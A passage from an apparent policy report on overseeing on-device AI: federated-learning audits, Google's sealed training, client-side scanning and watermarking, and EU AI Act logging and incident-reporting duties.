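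In the main tests, the auditor's data came from the same collection as the devices' data and had a similar mix of categories. A real auditor of a keyboard model would need a realistic sample of private typing, which federated learning is designed to avoid collecting. When the researchers gave each device only two of the ten categories, accuracy fell below 60% even without an attack. They also report that the audit excluded some honest devices when the data was very uneven and there were no attackers, because those devices' updates differed from the majority's.

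The larger problem is privacy, because the auditor has to see each device's update and the scheme therefore gives up the protection of secure aggregation. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could use the updates to reconstruct training data, and leave the solution to future work. Their method, which they call auditing, examines what each person's device contributes, so it reduces privacy as monitoring does. The organiser must also trust the auditor not to favour malicious devices. Zhang and colleagues suggest averaging the scores of several auditors, which would reduce that risk but expose the updates to more organisations.

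### Proof that participants followed the rules

*PoCoFL* (George, Mishra and Abidin, 2026) starts with a group of hospitals that train a diagnostic model together. The hospitals agree on rules in advance, such as a minimum quality for each contribution, but none of them can check that the others comply or see what the server does. The server can't see the hospitals' data.

PoCoFL turns each policy into a condition that a participant can prove it has met. Suppose a policy requires the error of a hospital's model on that hospital's own patients to be below an agreed threshold. The hospital commits to its dataset and its update. It then proves that the update produces a model that meets the threshold on the committed data, and that the dataset is as large as the hospital says. Size matters because it determines the hospital's weight in the average.

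The server checks these proofs, combines the accepted updates and proves that it used each one exactly once with the right weight. An auditor with the public messages can repeat all the checks later without seeing any patient's data. Unlike limits on updates or FL-OA's trust scores, this makes the server accountable too.

George and colleagues tested the effect of the rules in a simulation where 100 participants trained a model on images of handwritten digits over 100 rounds. In two of the rounds, 20% of the participants sent a useless model that output "0" for every image. The researchers separately measured the resources the proofs required, using five participants and a server with 32 virtual processors.

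| Rule | What the test measured | With the rule | Without it | Time for a participant to make one proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good enough on the participant's own data | Accuracy of the shared model | 49.4% | 33.1% | 80 seconds |
| Limited forgetting of earlier tasks | Accuracy on the first of four tasks at the end | 32.9% | 18.8% | 542 seconds |
| Agreed method of adapting the model locally | Accuracy of the local models | 90.5% | 83.7% | 640 seconds |
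| Size limit on an encrypted update | Not tested | – | – | 2.5 seconds |

The researchers ran the accuracy tests without the proofs, so the results show what would happen if every participant either obeyed the rules or had its contribution rejected, but not that the whole system can run at that scale. The attack was crude, and the researchers chose the thresholds by repeated experiment. The rule on forgetting mostly moved errors from one task to another. It protected the first task but lowered accuracy on the newest one from 28.5% to 21.4%, and the average over all four tasks barely changed.

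Checking a proof takes less than four seconds, so an auditor would need little computing time. Making one takes much more computation. The proof that took 80 seconds to make covered only four small images, and a phone has far less computing power than the test server. Hospitals could perhaps make such proofs for small models, but phones could not make them for a language model.

Privacy depends on which version the participants choose. In the first three, the dataset stays secret but the server can read each update. The fourth also hides the updates, encrypting them so that three servers must cooperate to decrypt the total. Its rule is an ordinary size limit, so it has the same weakness against rare inputs that Lycklama and colleagues found.

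A proof also applies only to the data that a hospital committed to, which may not be genuine. A hospital could invent patient records, train on them and prove truthfully that its model works well on them. Registering datasets when hospitals join would prevent later substitutions, but someone would still have to check the original records. The server's proof also does not show that the server recorded every update it received, so its operator could deliberately leave out a hospital unless the hospitals kept a public record of submissions.

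### Google's sealed training

In September 2026 Google described a system that moves training from phones to its servers. In the old system, phones computed updates and secure aggregation hid them. In the new one, phones upload the training data itself, encrypted, and sealed programs on the servers do the training. Google already uses the system for Gboard models.

The system works like the one behind the analytics in Google's Recorder app and reuses its main components, including the key service. Unless Ana has opted out, her phone encrypts the data under an access policy published in a transparency log, and the key service gives decryption keys only to programs listed in the policy. Google can't later add programs to the policy for data it already has.

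For a training job, the policy contains the program's full Python source code and hashes of the software that runs it. A sealed machine runs the program and can share the work with other machines after checking their attestation. Google's staff see only what the program releases, and the program has to add enough noise to meet its stated level of differential privacy. In a sample policy from Daly and colleagues, the program stops with an error if the privacy loss would exceed a fixed maximum.

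A crash could weaken this protection. If the program repeated a round with fresh noise, Google would have two noisy versions of the same result and could average away some of the noise. The key service therefore tracks what the program has released. If a program that publishes a model every ten rounds fails during round 206, it can resume from the state saved after any of rounds 200 to 205, but not from an earlier one.

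Daly and colleagues compared the old and new systems on Gboard models for Japanese and English.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese: devices that contributed | 8.5 million | 17.8 million uploads |
| Japanese: time | 38 days, including training | About six days, before training began |
| English: most rounds that one device took part in, out of 5,000 | 8 | 3 |
| English: privacy budget in the live test | 0.641 | 0.215 |
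| English: training time | Two months | Three weeks |

In the old system, 35.5 million devices were available at some point during the Japanese training. Of these, 20.5 million never received any work and 6.5 million received some but never finished it. Phones that were available often, or at unpopular times, were more likely to take part. Uploading encrypted data takes much less effort than training, so phones rarely failed to do it, and the new system used all 17.8 million uploads. The 38 days and the six days are not directly comparable, because the new system still had to train the model afterwards. The English figures give a better idea of the time saved.

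Collecting the data first also improved privacy. The English model used 6,500 contributions in each of 5,000 rounds, or 32.5 million in total. With 11.8 million uploads to choose from, the program could spread these contributions so that no device took part more than three times. Limiting how often one person's data enters the training reduces the noise needed to hide it.

The privacy budget in the table is measured in zCDP, which suits training with many noisy steps. It fell by a factor of three, while typing speed and the rate at which people changed suggestions stayed about the same. Under the standard conversion, allowing a one-in-a-million chance of failure, the equivalent ε fell from about 6.6 to 3.7, which is less than a twofold improvement.

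So far Google has trained models with up to 10 million parameters this way, while the language models that phones now run have billions. Daly and colleagues expect that much larger models will need graphics processors and faster connections between the sealed machines.

### What outsiders can and cannot read

With the old system, an expert could take apart the software on a phone and check that it used secure aggregation, but could not check the server. This mattered because secure aggregation relies on the other phones being real. A dishonest server could pretend to be 999 phones, add Ana's as the thousandth, and subtract its own 999 updates from the total to recover hers. Bonawitz and colleagues required a public registry of identities to guard against this.

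Anyone can read the new system's access policies, even without a participating phone. The sealed software is built reproducibly from published source code, so an outsider can rebuild it and compare the result with the hash in the policy. An auditor can then confirm that the program limits each person's influence and adds the promised noise. Daly and colleagues explain what auditors could check, but do not report that any independent auditor has checked it.

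Part of the processing may stay secret, however, because Google can load unpublished code or settings when the program runs and apply them to each user's data separately. The mathematical guarantee still holds, because the published part of the program limits what any one person can contribute, whatever the secret part does. Daly and colleagues note an exception for leaks through the hardware.

But the secret part could determine what the model learns. It might drop messages in a certain dialect, or keep only those about a particular subject. An auditor could show that the model reveals little about Ana and still not know which of her messages Google used to train it, or why. That selection may be the most important step for an audit of bias.

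The new design could also make poisoning easier to control. The sealed program computes every update itself, so an attacker can upload false data from a phone but can't submit an invented update. The program could also compare contributions, as an organiser does when updates are visible, without showing them to anyone. Daly and colleagues report no tests against poisoning, and false data about rare inputs would probably still be hard to detect.

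### Is it still decentralised?

Google's researchers changed their definition of federated learning in 2024. The original definition required training data to stay on the device. The new one requires that people keep control over their data, the programs that can use it and how those programs anonymise it. Google's new system meets this definition, although its servers hold encrypted raw data from millions of people.

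That differs greatly from the idea behind DP-3T, the decentralised contact-tracing protocol, whose designers wanted a server that held nothing worth stealing. Google's protection is stronger than a promise like the one Singapore's ministers made about tracing data, because the key service should refuse any program outside the policy, including one that Google writes later. But it depends on the secrets inside AMD's and Intel's processors staying hidden, and researchers have already extracted secrets from sealed environments on current hardware.

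A failure would also be worse in the new system, because an attacker who broke into its sealed machines could read the training data itself. Defeating secure aggregation in the old system would give an attacker updates, from which they might recover some words. Google limits the period of risk by having the decryption keys expire, after 30 days in one example, but the key service enforces this only on a best-effort basis.

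The exchange seems reasonable for a keyboard model. Google gets a better privacy guarantee for the finished model, and outsiders can check most of a process they previously had to trust. The case is weaker for more sensitive data, such as medical records, where a single breach could do more harm than years of slightly noisier training. Hospitals may prefer to keep the records themselves and accept slower methods that make less of the process visible.

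## How can misuse be detected when the model is on the user's machine?

Suppose Ben uses a model on his laptop to write phishing emails. Privacy-preserving statistics might show that such misuse is growing, but they can't identify Ben, and an auditor who tests the model with invented prompts will never see Ben's prompts. To stop or catch him while he is writing, software has to monitor what he does.

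Client-side scanning checks content on the user's device for forbidden material and sometimes reports what it finds to someone else. Most of the debate about it concerns photographs and messages, but the same designs could apply to a model's prompts and answers. Another option is to send each prompt to a server for checking before the local model runs.

| Design | Example | What leaves the device | Who learns of misuse |
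|---|---|---|---|
| Filter that only blocks | Copiers that refuse banknotes | Nothing | Nobody |
| Warning to the user | Apple's Communication Safety | Nothing, except a notice to parents in the first design | The user |
| Cloud check before local generation | Microsoft Paint | Every prompt | Microsoft |
| Report after a threshold | Apple's 2021 plan for iCloud Photos | A sealed record of every uploaded photo, unreadable below the threshold | Apple, then a child safety organisation |
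| Report on every match | A keyword scanner for messages | Each flagged item | A company or the police |

### Filters and warnings

The software that stops scanners and copiers from reproducing banknotes checks only for banknotes and doesn't report what it blocks. A local language model could have a similar filter, such as a small second model that checks each prompt and blocks requests for phishing emails. Mistakes would do limited harm. A teacher who wanted a sample phishing email for a class would be refused but not investigated.

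The same secrecy protects Ben. A hosted service can suspend his account after several blocked requests, but when the filter runs on his laptop, he can reword his request as many times as he likes. The filter's maker also never learns which requests got through.

A warning leaves the decision to the user. Communication Safety, a feature for children's accounts that Apple announced for its Messages app in August 2021, uses a model on the phone to look for sexually explicit pictures (Apple, 2021). Before the child views or sends one, the phone gives two warnings and asks each time whether to continue. In the original design, parents of children under 13 could choose to be notified if the child continued past the second warning, and that warning told the child so. The phone didn't notify the parents if the child stopped, and it didn't notify Apple in either case.

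Even a notice to parents can harm a child. In *Bugs in our pockets*, Abelson, Anderson and colleagues (2024) point out that most threats to children come from people they know, including relatives, and that some children need privacy at home. Apple left out the parental notice when it launched the feature in December 2021.

Warnings work when the user wants to avoid the harm. For example, an employee may be glad to learn that a draft contains a client's private data. But a warning is unlikely to stop someone writing a phishing email, because they already know what they are doing.

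### A cloud check before local generation

Microsoft Paint can generate pictures on Copilot+ PCs, which are Windows computers with a special processor for AI. The model runs on the PC, but the user needs an internet connection and a Microsoft account. Microsoft says on its support page that the safety checks run in the cloud. Microsoft collects prompts along with device and user identifiers to prevent and monitor abuse, and it may suspend people who repeatedly try to make harmful images. It says it does not store the pictures.

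*Microsoft Paint and Photos Embed Server-Issued GUIDs as Invisible Watermarks* (Li, 2026) describes how Paint watermarks the images it generates, based on reverse-engineering the program. Paint first sends the user's prompt to Microsoft's moderation server, which returns a moderated version and a 16-byte identifier. The model on the PC then generates the image. Paint checks the image and hides the identifier in its pixels. If it can't embed the identifier, it shows an error and the user gets no image. Turning off Paint's visible watermark, a small Copilot logo, does not remove the hidden one.

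The hidden message is 144 bits long and consists of a fixed byte, the identifier and a checksum. Paint writes each bit at least three times, which makes the full message more likely to be recovered intact. The picture's attached credentials list the method as Microsoft's InvisMark, and *InvisMark* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2024) reports that the technique recovers over 97% of bits after various changes to an image. If each bit had an independent 97% chance of surviving, all 144 would survive only about 1% of the time. With three copies of each bit and a majority vote, the figure rises to about 68%.

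According to CyberInsider, the identifier appears to be unique to one picture, not to a device or user, so a stranger who extracts it can't tell who made the picture. Microsoft might be able to, depending on what it records, because it receives the user's identifiers and issues the picture's identifier in the same process. *Models on Device, Governance in the Cloud* (2026) notes that Microsoft has not said how long it keeps its logs, and that Li examined the traffic between the PC and the server, not Microsoft's databases. The commentary also says that Paint uploads the finished picture so that Microsoft can sign its credentials.

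Paint gives Microsoft much of the oversight it would have if it ran the model itself. Microsoft can update its filter immediately, count blocked requests and suspend accounts. But users lose most of the privacy they might expect from local generation. Paint sends Microsoft every prompt, including innocent ones, so it reveals more readable content than Apple's plan for reporting criminals would have.

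A mark of origin does not need this arrangement. According to *Models on Device, Governance in the Cloud*, Apple's photo editing adds an invisible watermark that identifies a picture as AI-edited, and no public document shows it contacting a server for each edit. The EU's AI Act requires providers to make AI output detectable by machine, but not to number each picture.

### Apple's plan to report after a threshold

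Apple announced another, far more controversial feature on the same day as Communication Safety. It would have searched the photos people uploaded to iCloud for known child sexual abuse images. New America's *A Technical Explainer on Apple’s Concerning Privacy Changes* (2021) notes that Apple presented three separate changes together, although they affected different people and products. The photo plan did not involve generative AI, but it remains the most fully specified design for reporting a user only after repeated matches.

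The search relied on perceptual hashes, which are short fingerprints of images that stay the same when somebody resizes, crops or compresses the image. Child safety organisations would supply the hashes of known abuse images. Apple would keep only those that at least two organisations operating under different governments had submitted independently. It would then encrypt the list and include it in the iPhone's operating system.

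Suppose Ben uploads a holiday photo. His phone computes its hash with an algorithm called NeuralHash and compares it with the encrypted list. Because of the encryption, the phone can't tell whether the photo matched. It puts the result and a low-resolution copy of the photo into an encrypted "safety voucher" and uploads the voucher with the photo. If Ben turns off iCloud Photos, the phone doesn't check his photos.

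Apple's server can open the matching vouchers only when an account has enough of them. Decentralized Thoughts' *The Private Set Intersection (PSI) Protocol of the Apple CSAM Detection System* (2021) describes the method as a threshold version of private set intersection, a technique for finding the items that two lists share without revealing the rest. The threshold works by splitting a key. If two matches were enough, the phone could choose a line such as

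y = 5 + 3x

and use its value at x = 0, which is 5, as the key. Each matching voucher would give the server one point on the line, such as (1, 8) or (2, 11). Lines through a single point can start anywhere, so one voucher reveals nothing about the key, but two points determine the line and therefore the key. For a threshold of 30, the phone uses a curve that 30 points determine and 29 do not.

Ben's phone would also mix in fake vouchers, so that Apple couldn't count the real matches of someone below the threshold. Once someone passed the threshold, Apple could open only the matching vouchers and see the low-resolution copies. A second, different hash would check these copies, and then a human reviewer would look at them. If the reviewer confirmed that they showed child abuse, Apple would disable the account and report it to a child safety organisation, which in the United States works with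 the police.

Apple tested NeuralHash on 100 million photos that were not abuse images and found three false matches. To be cautious, it assumed a much worse rate of one in a million. Suppose Ben has 20,000 innocent photos. At that rate he should expect 0.02 false matches, so if one match were enough, Apple would wrongly flag about 2% of people with libraries like his. The chance of 30 or more false matches is roughly

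e^(−λ) × λ³⁰ / 30!

where λ is the expected number, here 0.02. The result is practically zero. The chance stays below Apple's target of one in a trillion for libraries of up to about 5.7 million photos.

The formula assumes that false matches are independent, but they might not be. If one picture in a burst of nearly identical ones matches by mistake, the others probably will too. Somebody could also send Ben harmless-looking pictures designed to match. Apple's second hash and human reviewers were meant to catch both problems. They would protect Ben from a false report, but if a reviewer caught the mistake, a stranger would already have looked at his photos.

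### The objections and Apple's replies

Abelson and thirteen other security researchers conclude that no design for client-side scanning can substantially help the police without seriously endangering law-abiding people, though they accept that Apple used some of the best talent in cryptography. One of the researchers, Carmela Troncoso, also worked on the DP-3T contact-tracing protocol.

Their main concern is that a scanner can search for other things. A new list of hashes would turn a search for abuse images into a search for political cartoons, and a software update could extend it from photographs to text. They add that the EU, Britain and Australia already have laws that let governments make companies redirect existing scanning. Unlike antivirus software, which also examines private files, this kind of scanner works against the device's owner.

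Apple replied that it would refuse any request to search for other material, and it described technical barriers to a secret change. Every user in the world would receive the same operating system and the same list, so Apple could not single out a dissident. If a government added a cartoon to one organisation's list, the attempt would fail unless an organisation under another government submitted the same cartoon. Even then, Apple's reviewers would see that the image was a cartoon and would not report the user.

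These barriers would stop one government from acting alone in secret, but two could cooperate to get around them. Abelson and colleagues recall that American and German intelligence services secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of encryption equipment, for decades. The barriers are also weaker against an open order. A parliament could require Apple to search for other images and to instruct its reviewers accordingly, and Apple would have to obey, fight in court or leave the country. Singapore's ministers may have been equally sincere in what they said about contact-tracing data, but the police later used an ordinary legal power to obtain it.

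Critics also asked how anyone could check the system. *The Broken Promise of Apple’s Announced Forbidden-photo Reporting System* (2021), published on 10 August, argued that Apple's privacy claims were unconvincing without mechanisms for accountability. Apple replied in a document three days later, as MacRumors' *Apple Outlines Security and Privacy of CSAM Detection System in New Document* (2021) reported. Apple promised to publish a fingerprint of the encrypted list, which users could compare with the one on their phones. An outside auditor could visit Apple and confirm that it had built the list only from hashes that several organisations had supplied.

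That audit would cover the software and the list of hashes, but the auditor would not see the images behind the hashes. Apple would not see them either, because American law lets only one non-governmental organisation hold child sexual abuse material. The public would have to trust the child safety organisations to have listed nothing else.

Openness also helped attackers. Educated Guesswork, a technical blog, explained that someone who wanted to forge a match needed the NeuralHash algorithm and might get it by reverse-engineering the phone's software. Researchers needed to be able to do the same to verify the system, as Apple had promised they could. Researchers extracted a version of NeuralHash that month and soon produced different images with identical hashes. Apple could keep its second hash secret because it ran on a server, but this also prevented outsiders from inspecting it.

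Techdirt's *Client-Side Scanning Is An Insecure Nightmare* reports that Apple paused the plan within a month, citing the criticism. Apple abandoned it in December 2022. In August 2023 it accepted much of its critics' case, explaining that scanning everyone's stored photos would give data thieves new openings and that searching for one kind of content could lead to demands to search for others. Apple kept Communication Safety and later extended it to other apps.

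### When every match produces a report

Apple could promise so few mistakes because it was looking for copies of known images. Most misuse of a language model can't be detected this way because the text is new each time, as with Ben's phishing emails. A detector would have to judge what a text is for, which is hard because a fraudster and a teacher may type the same request.

Suppose a detector runs on 10 million devices, of which people are misusing 100. It catches all 100 but also wrongly flags 0.1% of innocent users. That is 0.001 × 9,999,900, or about 10,000 people. Of the roughly 10,100 users it flags, only 1% have done anything wrong, even though the detector is right about 99.9% of innocent users. A better detector helps, but it has to be very much better:

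| Innocent users wrongly flagged | Number of innocent users | Misusers as a share of everyone flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | About 10,000 | 1% |
| 0.01% | About 1,000 | 9% |
| 0.001% | About 100 | 50% |

The first row assumes a single check of each device. If the detector checked every device daily and its errors on different days were independent, it would wrongly flag almost 300,000 people at least once in a month.

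A company could have staff review each case before reporting anyone. At five minutes per case, 10,100 cases would take about 840 hours, which a large company could easily afford. The more serious problem is that reviewers would read the private writing of 10,000 innocent people.

A threshold like Apple's would remove many of these mistakes if they happened at random, but with text they tend to fall on the same people. Abelson and colleagues consider phones that scan messages for the roughly 5,000 words, many of them slang for drugs and guns, that the EU police agency Europol uses in keyword searches. Journalists, novelists, hunters and gun collectors would be flagged repeatedly, and a crime writer could pass a threshold of 30 sooner than a careful criminal would. A threshold also misses anyone who needs the model's help only once.

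More reports do not necessarily lead to more arrests. According to Abelson and colleagues, Facebook reported over 20 million cases of suspected child abuse material in one year in the United States alone, but there are no proper statistics on how many led to investigations or convictions. They reasonably argue that agencies should publish these figures before asking to extend scanning to people's devices.

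### Scanning proposals in the EU and Britain

Governments became interested in scanning on devices because end-to-end encryption prevents companies from scanning messages on their servers. *Balancing Safety and Privacy* (de Mello Barreto, 2025), a commentary on American law, gives the example of Meta, which reports abuse material it finds on public Facebook pages but can't detect such material in encrypted WhatsApp messages or help the police read them afterwards. Supporters of client-side scanning argue that it would let the police investigate serious crimes while messages stayed encrypted in transit. Abelson and colleagues reply that encryption means little to a user whose phone scans each message before encrypting it, and that such scanning amounts to mass surveillance without a warrant or any suspicion.

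The European Commission proposed a law in May 2022 under which authorities could order messaging services to look for known and new images of child abuse and for attempts to groom children. An encrypted service would in practice have had to scan on the device to comply. The European Parliament's position of November 2023 excluded end-to-end encrypted messages. In November 2025 the EU's governments agreed on a text that dropped compulsory detection and let companies continue to scan voluntarily. Parliament and the governments had not yet agreed on a common text at the end of 2025.

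Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 lets Ofcom, the communications regulator, require a service to use approved technology to find child abuse material, including in private messages. Ministers said while the bill was in Parliament that Ofcom would use this power only when technically feasible. By the end of 2025 Ofcom had not used it against an encrypted service. In December 2025 the government said it wanted to stop children from taking, sharing or viewing nude images on their phones, and would work with technology companies to do this.

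A filter that blocks such images on a child's phone without reporting anyone would avoid most of the objections to Apple's photo plan, but it would still raise the question of how adults prove their age to turn it off. A law that allowed scanning private messages on a phone would make it easier to argue for scanning private prompts, even though neither the EU proposal nor the British power was written to address misuse of local language models.

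### Monitoring only for the gravest threats

In a commentary, de Mello Barreto argues for compulsory monitoring limited to catastrophic misuse, such as help with biological weapons or attacks on critical infrastructure. Companies already watch for misuse voluntarily, but someone banned by one company can move to another. A law that only required companies to report what they found might discourage them from looking.

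American banking law offers a model. The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 required banks to keep records of customers' transactions and report large ones. The Supreme Court upheld it in 1974, partly because it covered specific kinds of transactions and the government still needed legal process to see the records. Conversations with an AI reveal more than bank records do, so de Mello Barreto suggests stricter safeguards. Automated systems would scan only for defined signs of catastrophic risk. Companies could not hand over unflagged conversations in bulk and would delete the data after a set period. The police could not use the data to pursue lesser crimes. Independent boards would watch for any expansion of the scheme, and users could sue over improper access.

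This plan is sensible for hosted services, which already have the conversations, but it fits local models badly. De Mello Barreto acknowledges that a move to local models would put conversations beyond the provider's reach unless somebody retrieved the device. Extending the mandate to a laptop would mean adding a scanner to it, with the dangers that Abelson and colleagues describe.

The legal precedents for searching prompts are also weaker when the model runs on the user's machine. American courts have traditionally given less protection to information that people voluntarily share with a company, but a prompt that stays on Ben's laptop has not been shared with anyone. One federal appeals court upheld the duty to report child abuse material, but stressed that companies remained free not to search for it. A law that made every laptop search its owner's prompts would remove that freedom.

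The ratio of false alarms to real cases rises as misuse gets rarer. If 10 of the 10 million devices belonged to would-be bioterrorists, the detector with a 0.1% error rate would flag about 1,000 innocent people for each of them. The stakes might justify reviewing that many cases, but detection would also work only if the terrorists kept using a model with a scanner. Monitoring is more likely to work in products that send their hardest requests to a server, since requests for help with a complex attack would probably be among them. But the operator has to be able to read those requests, and Apple deliberately designed Private Cloud Compute so that it can't.

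### When the user controls the model

With an open-weight model, the user can leave out any filter, warning or reporting channel. Overseers can still act before the developer releases the model, on the sites that distribute it, and wherever its output causes harm.

Release is the last point at which one organisation can withhold the model from everybody, because nobody can recall the copies afterwards. Before release, the developer can test what the model would do in the hands of someone determined to misuse it, and then delay the release or keep the parameters private. Sokhansanj describes a group of researchers who promised to evaluate AI models for designing biological molecules before releasing them, but had not yet agreed which capabilities would trigger an evaluation or what standards it should meet. One such model, Evo, has 7 billion parameters and can generate DNA sequences on a high-end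 desktop computer. However, Sokhansanj found no reports of anyone using generative AI to make a harmful biological agent.

Developers can also attach licences that forbid uses such as fraud and disinformation. Sokhansanj doubts that courts would enforce these licences, partly because copyright may not cover a model's parameters. In practice, companies enforce their terms by cutting off a customer's access, but they can't cut off access to a model on the customer's own computer.

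Distribution sites can remove a model or make it harder to find. Hugging Face, the main site for open-weight models, quickly took down one that a developer had trained on posts from a notoriously hateful section of the forum 4chan, but other sites kept offering it. Removal therefore reduces casual use but doesn't stop a determined person, and it has no effect on existing copies.

Sokhansanj proposes that communities of developers watch open projects for early signs of danger, because their code, data and discussions are often public. Researchers have already built a program that looks for ethical violations in the public records of software projects. Such a system could find a tool advertised for fraud, but not Ben, who downloads an ordinary model and publishes nothing. Researchers linked to China's army published their work adapting Meta's Llama for military use, which is how American policymakers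 learned of it.

Marks of origin can show where a picture or text came from, but only if the software that made it added one. Sokhansanj notes that people can use AI to strip even robust invisible watermarks, and therefore proposes voluntary marks, which journalists and other professions would develop and support as a social norm. These could help honest people prove where their work came from. The lack of a mark on Ben's email would still be weak evidence of misuse, because many innocent people would also leave their work unmarked, some for good reasons such as political anonymity.

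Sokhansanj also proposes "ethical runtime environments", optional layers of software that enforce limits the user has chosen. A therapist could block answers that might harm a vulnerable patient, and a laboratory could log what its staff ask. The software could also check that nobody had secretly replaced the model with a malicious copy. These measures protect well against accidents and attacks on the user, but not against a user who means harm, because that user can switch them off.

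The proposal most likely to change behaviour is a "safe harbour", which would legally protect developers and users who take reasonable precautions. A developer might qualify by testing a model for dangerous abilities and documenting its limits. Developers can usually be identified and have assets to lose in a lawsuit, so the law can influence them even when it cannot reach an anonymous user. Ohio similarly protects organisations from lawsuits over data breaches if they maintain reasonable security. Critics say such laws can give powerful companies blanket immunity, and Sokhansanj concedes that it is hard to decide who should set the conditions. If developers could qualify through paperwork alone, the protection would make misuse no easier to detect and would leave victims with nobody to sue.

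The remaining option is to investigate where the harm appears. Ben's phishing emails have to reach somebody's inbox, and the money has to go into an account. Email providers can look for bulk sending, banks can trace payments, and victims can complain. None of them needs to know which model Ben used. If the evidence points to him, the police can seek a warrant to search his laptop instead of scanning 10 million laptops.

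Investigators may never learn which model was misused. Sokhansanj cites a report that found generative AI in the election campaigns of 80% of the countries that voted in 2024. Most of the models remained unknown, though in a few cases people said they had used ChatGPT. By contrast, Microsoft and OpenAI controlled the servers that ran GPT-4, so they could report in February 2024 that groups backed by Russia and North Korea had tried to use it for hacking. The same groups could now use a local model at least as capable as GPT-4.

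This loss is tolerable for fraud, because prosecutors can prove the crime from the emails and payments regardless of which program wrote the text. But an investigation of a biological attack comes too late if it begins with the first victims. Releasing a model that can help someone build a biological weapon therefore deserves much more scrutiny than releasing one that can write a convincing email.

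## What can regulators require makers of on-device AI to record and report?

Investigators who start from a harm need a record of what the software did. A phone or car keeps one only if the maker built the software to do so, and the customer, the maker or both may hold it. The EU's AI Act sets detailed rules for these records, while EU privacy law restricts how makers may collect them.

### Which on-device systems are high-risk

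The Act's record-keeping duties apply only to "high-risk" systems. These include AI for uses the Act lists as sensitive, such as screening job applicants, marking exams or deciding who gets credit. They also include AI that is itself a regulated product, or a safety component of one, if EU safety law requires an independent body to assess that product. Many medical devices qualify this way.

Most of the AI on people's phones is in neither group. An amendment to the Act, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), clarified that AI used only for convenience, user assistance or better performance is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger health or safety. Phones are also radio equipment and may need an independent assessment of how they use the radio spectrum. Under the amendment, an assessment needed only for that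 reason no longer counts towards classifying the phone's AI as high-risk.

A keyboard, a notification summariser and a general assistant are not normally high-risk, even though people ask assistants whether two medicines are safe together. The same model can become part of a high-risk system if a developer builds it into an app meant to diagnose disease. The developer and the model's supplier must then agree in writing on what information and technical access the developer will get. A supplier that offers only open-source tools is exempt unless it supplies a general-purpose model.

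Cars are on a separate list. The Act applies to them mostly indirectly, through requirements that the EU is to write into vehicle law. The 2026 amendment moved machinery to the same list.

### Who has to keep the log

*Article 12*, as published by the European Commission, requires that high-risk systems be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks, monitor the system's performance after sale and supervise its operation. The article specifies minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a public place. Those logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, what input produced a match and who verified the result. Developers of other high-risk systems can choose what to record, and the article does not prevent them from leaving the log on the customer's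 device.

A separate article requires providers, the companies that develop a system and put it on the market, to keep logs for at least six months, but only "to the extent such logs are under their control", according to the text in activeMind.legal's *Article 19*. The matching rule for deployers, the organisations and professionals who use the system, has the same limit, according to the text reproduced by the compliance firm Blue Note Logic.

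Suppose a recruitment agency screens applicants with a model on its own laptops. The developer can't reach the logs, so the agency has to keep them. A consumer has no such duty, because the AI Act exempts people who use AI for purely personal purposes from the duties of deployers, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. The developer must still make the app able to write a log, but if the log stays on the phone, the owner can delete it.

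The scope of the record-keeping duty depends largely on the word "control", which the Act does not define. A developer arguably controls a log that its app can upload on command, even before any upload, but not a log encrypted with a key held only on the phone. If regulators accept this reading, a company can shrink its duty by giving up access to the records. That would be good for privacy, but investigators would depend on the customer for access to the log.

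### Monitoring and incident reports

Under *Article 72* in the European Commission's edition, a provider must also collect and analyse data on its system's performance "actively and systematically" throughout the system's life. The data may come from deployers or "other sources", and the effort must be proportionate to the risk. The article doesn't mention telemetry, so a provider could perhaps comply by combining complaints, published research and its own tests on phones it buys from a shop. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for monitoring plans, which could settle how much of this is enough.

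The duty to report incidents depends more on what the provider happens to learn. A "serious incident" includes death or serious harm to health, serious harm to property or the environment, and a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. *Article 73*, in the Commission's text, gives a provider at most 15 days to report one, 10 days if somebody has died, and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider may send an incomplete report first and add to it later.

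The deadlines for reporting an incident run from the day the provider or deployer becomes aware of it. A company that deploys a faulty system has to tell the provider, but a consumer does not have to. A provider with no telemetry and a poor complaints desk might therefore never learn of the harm, and so miss no deadline. A regulator would have a better case under the monitoring rule, by arguing that the provider should have looked for the harm.

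The same article prohibits a provider from altering the system, before informing the authorities, in a way that could affect a later evaluation of what went wrong. On phones, an automatic update could replace a faulty model on most customers' devices within days. The provider can preserve the evidence by archiving every version it releases, which requires no data about users.

### What applies in December 2026

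Few of these duties apply yet. The 2026 amendment postponed the rules on high-risk systems because the technical standards and the national authorities were not ready.

| Rule | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated content so that machines can detect it | 2 August 2026; 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market |
| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of real people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
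| Making and keeping logs, for the listed sensitive uses | 2 December 2027 |
| Making and keeping logs, for regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Monitoring after sale and reporting incidents | Formally 2 August 2026, but only for high-risk systems |

The last row is confusing. The website artificialintelligenceact.eu gives August 2026 as the start of incident reporting, and the amendment did not change that date. But the section of the Act that determines which systems are high-risk will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest, so probably no maker of on-device AI has to file an incident report today.

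Even the new dates leave developers little time to prepare. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, records that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one standard, on quality management, in October 2026 and were still working on the others.

Older systems may stay exempt for much longer. If a provider sells the first unit of a system before the relevant date, it can keep selling identical units without meeting the new requirements. The Act applies to the system only if its design changes significantly, except that providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. This exemption suits machines that stay the same for years, but apps change every few weeks, so providers and regulators will have to decide whether a retrained model counts as a significant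 change.

The new ban on sexual images already affects on-device AI, including image generators that would not count as high-risk. A provider breaks the ban if it offers a tool designed to make such images, or if users can foreseeably and repeatedly get them without significant technical changes and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards to prevent this and to correct misuse that it observes or hears about. The European Union's explanatory text suggests that providers with effective control over a system, for instance through a website, might track the methods people use to misuse it. For other providers, the corrections must be reasonable given how they released the system, including as open source. The maker of a generator that runs on a laptop could probably comply without monitoring its users, by including a good filter and quickly blocking reported workarounds.

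### What privacy law allows a maker to collect

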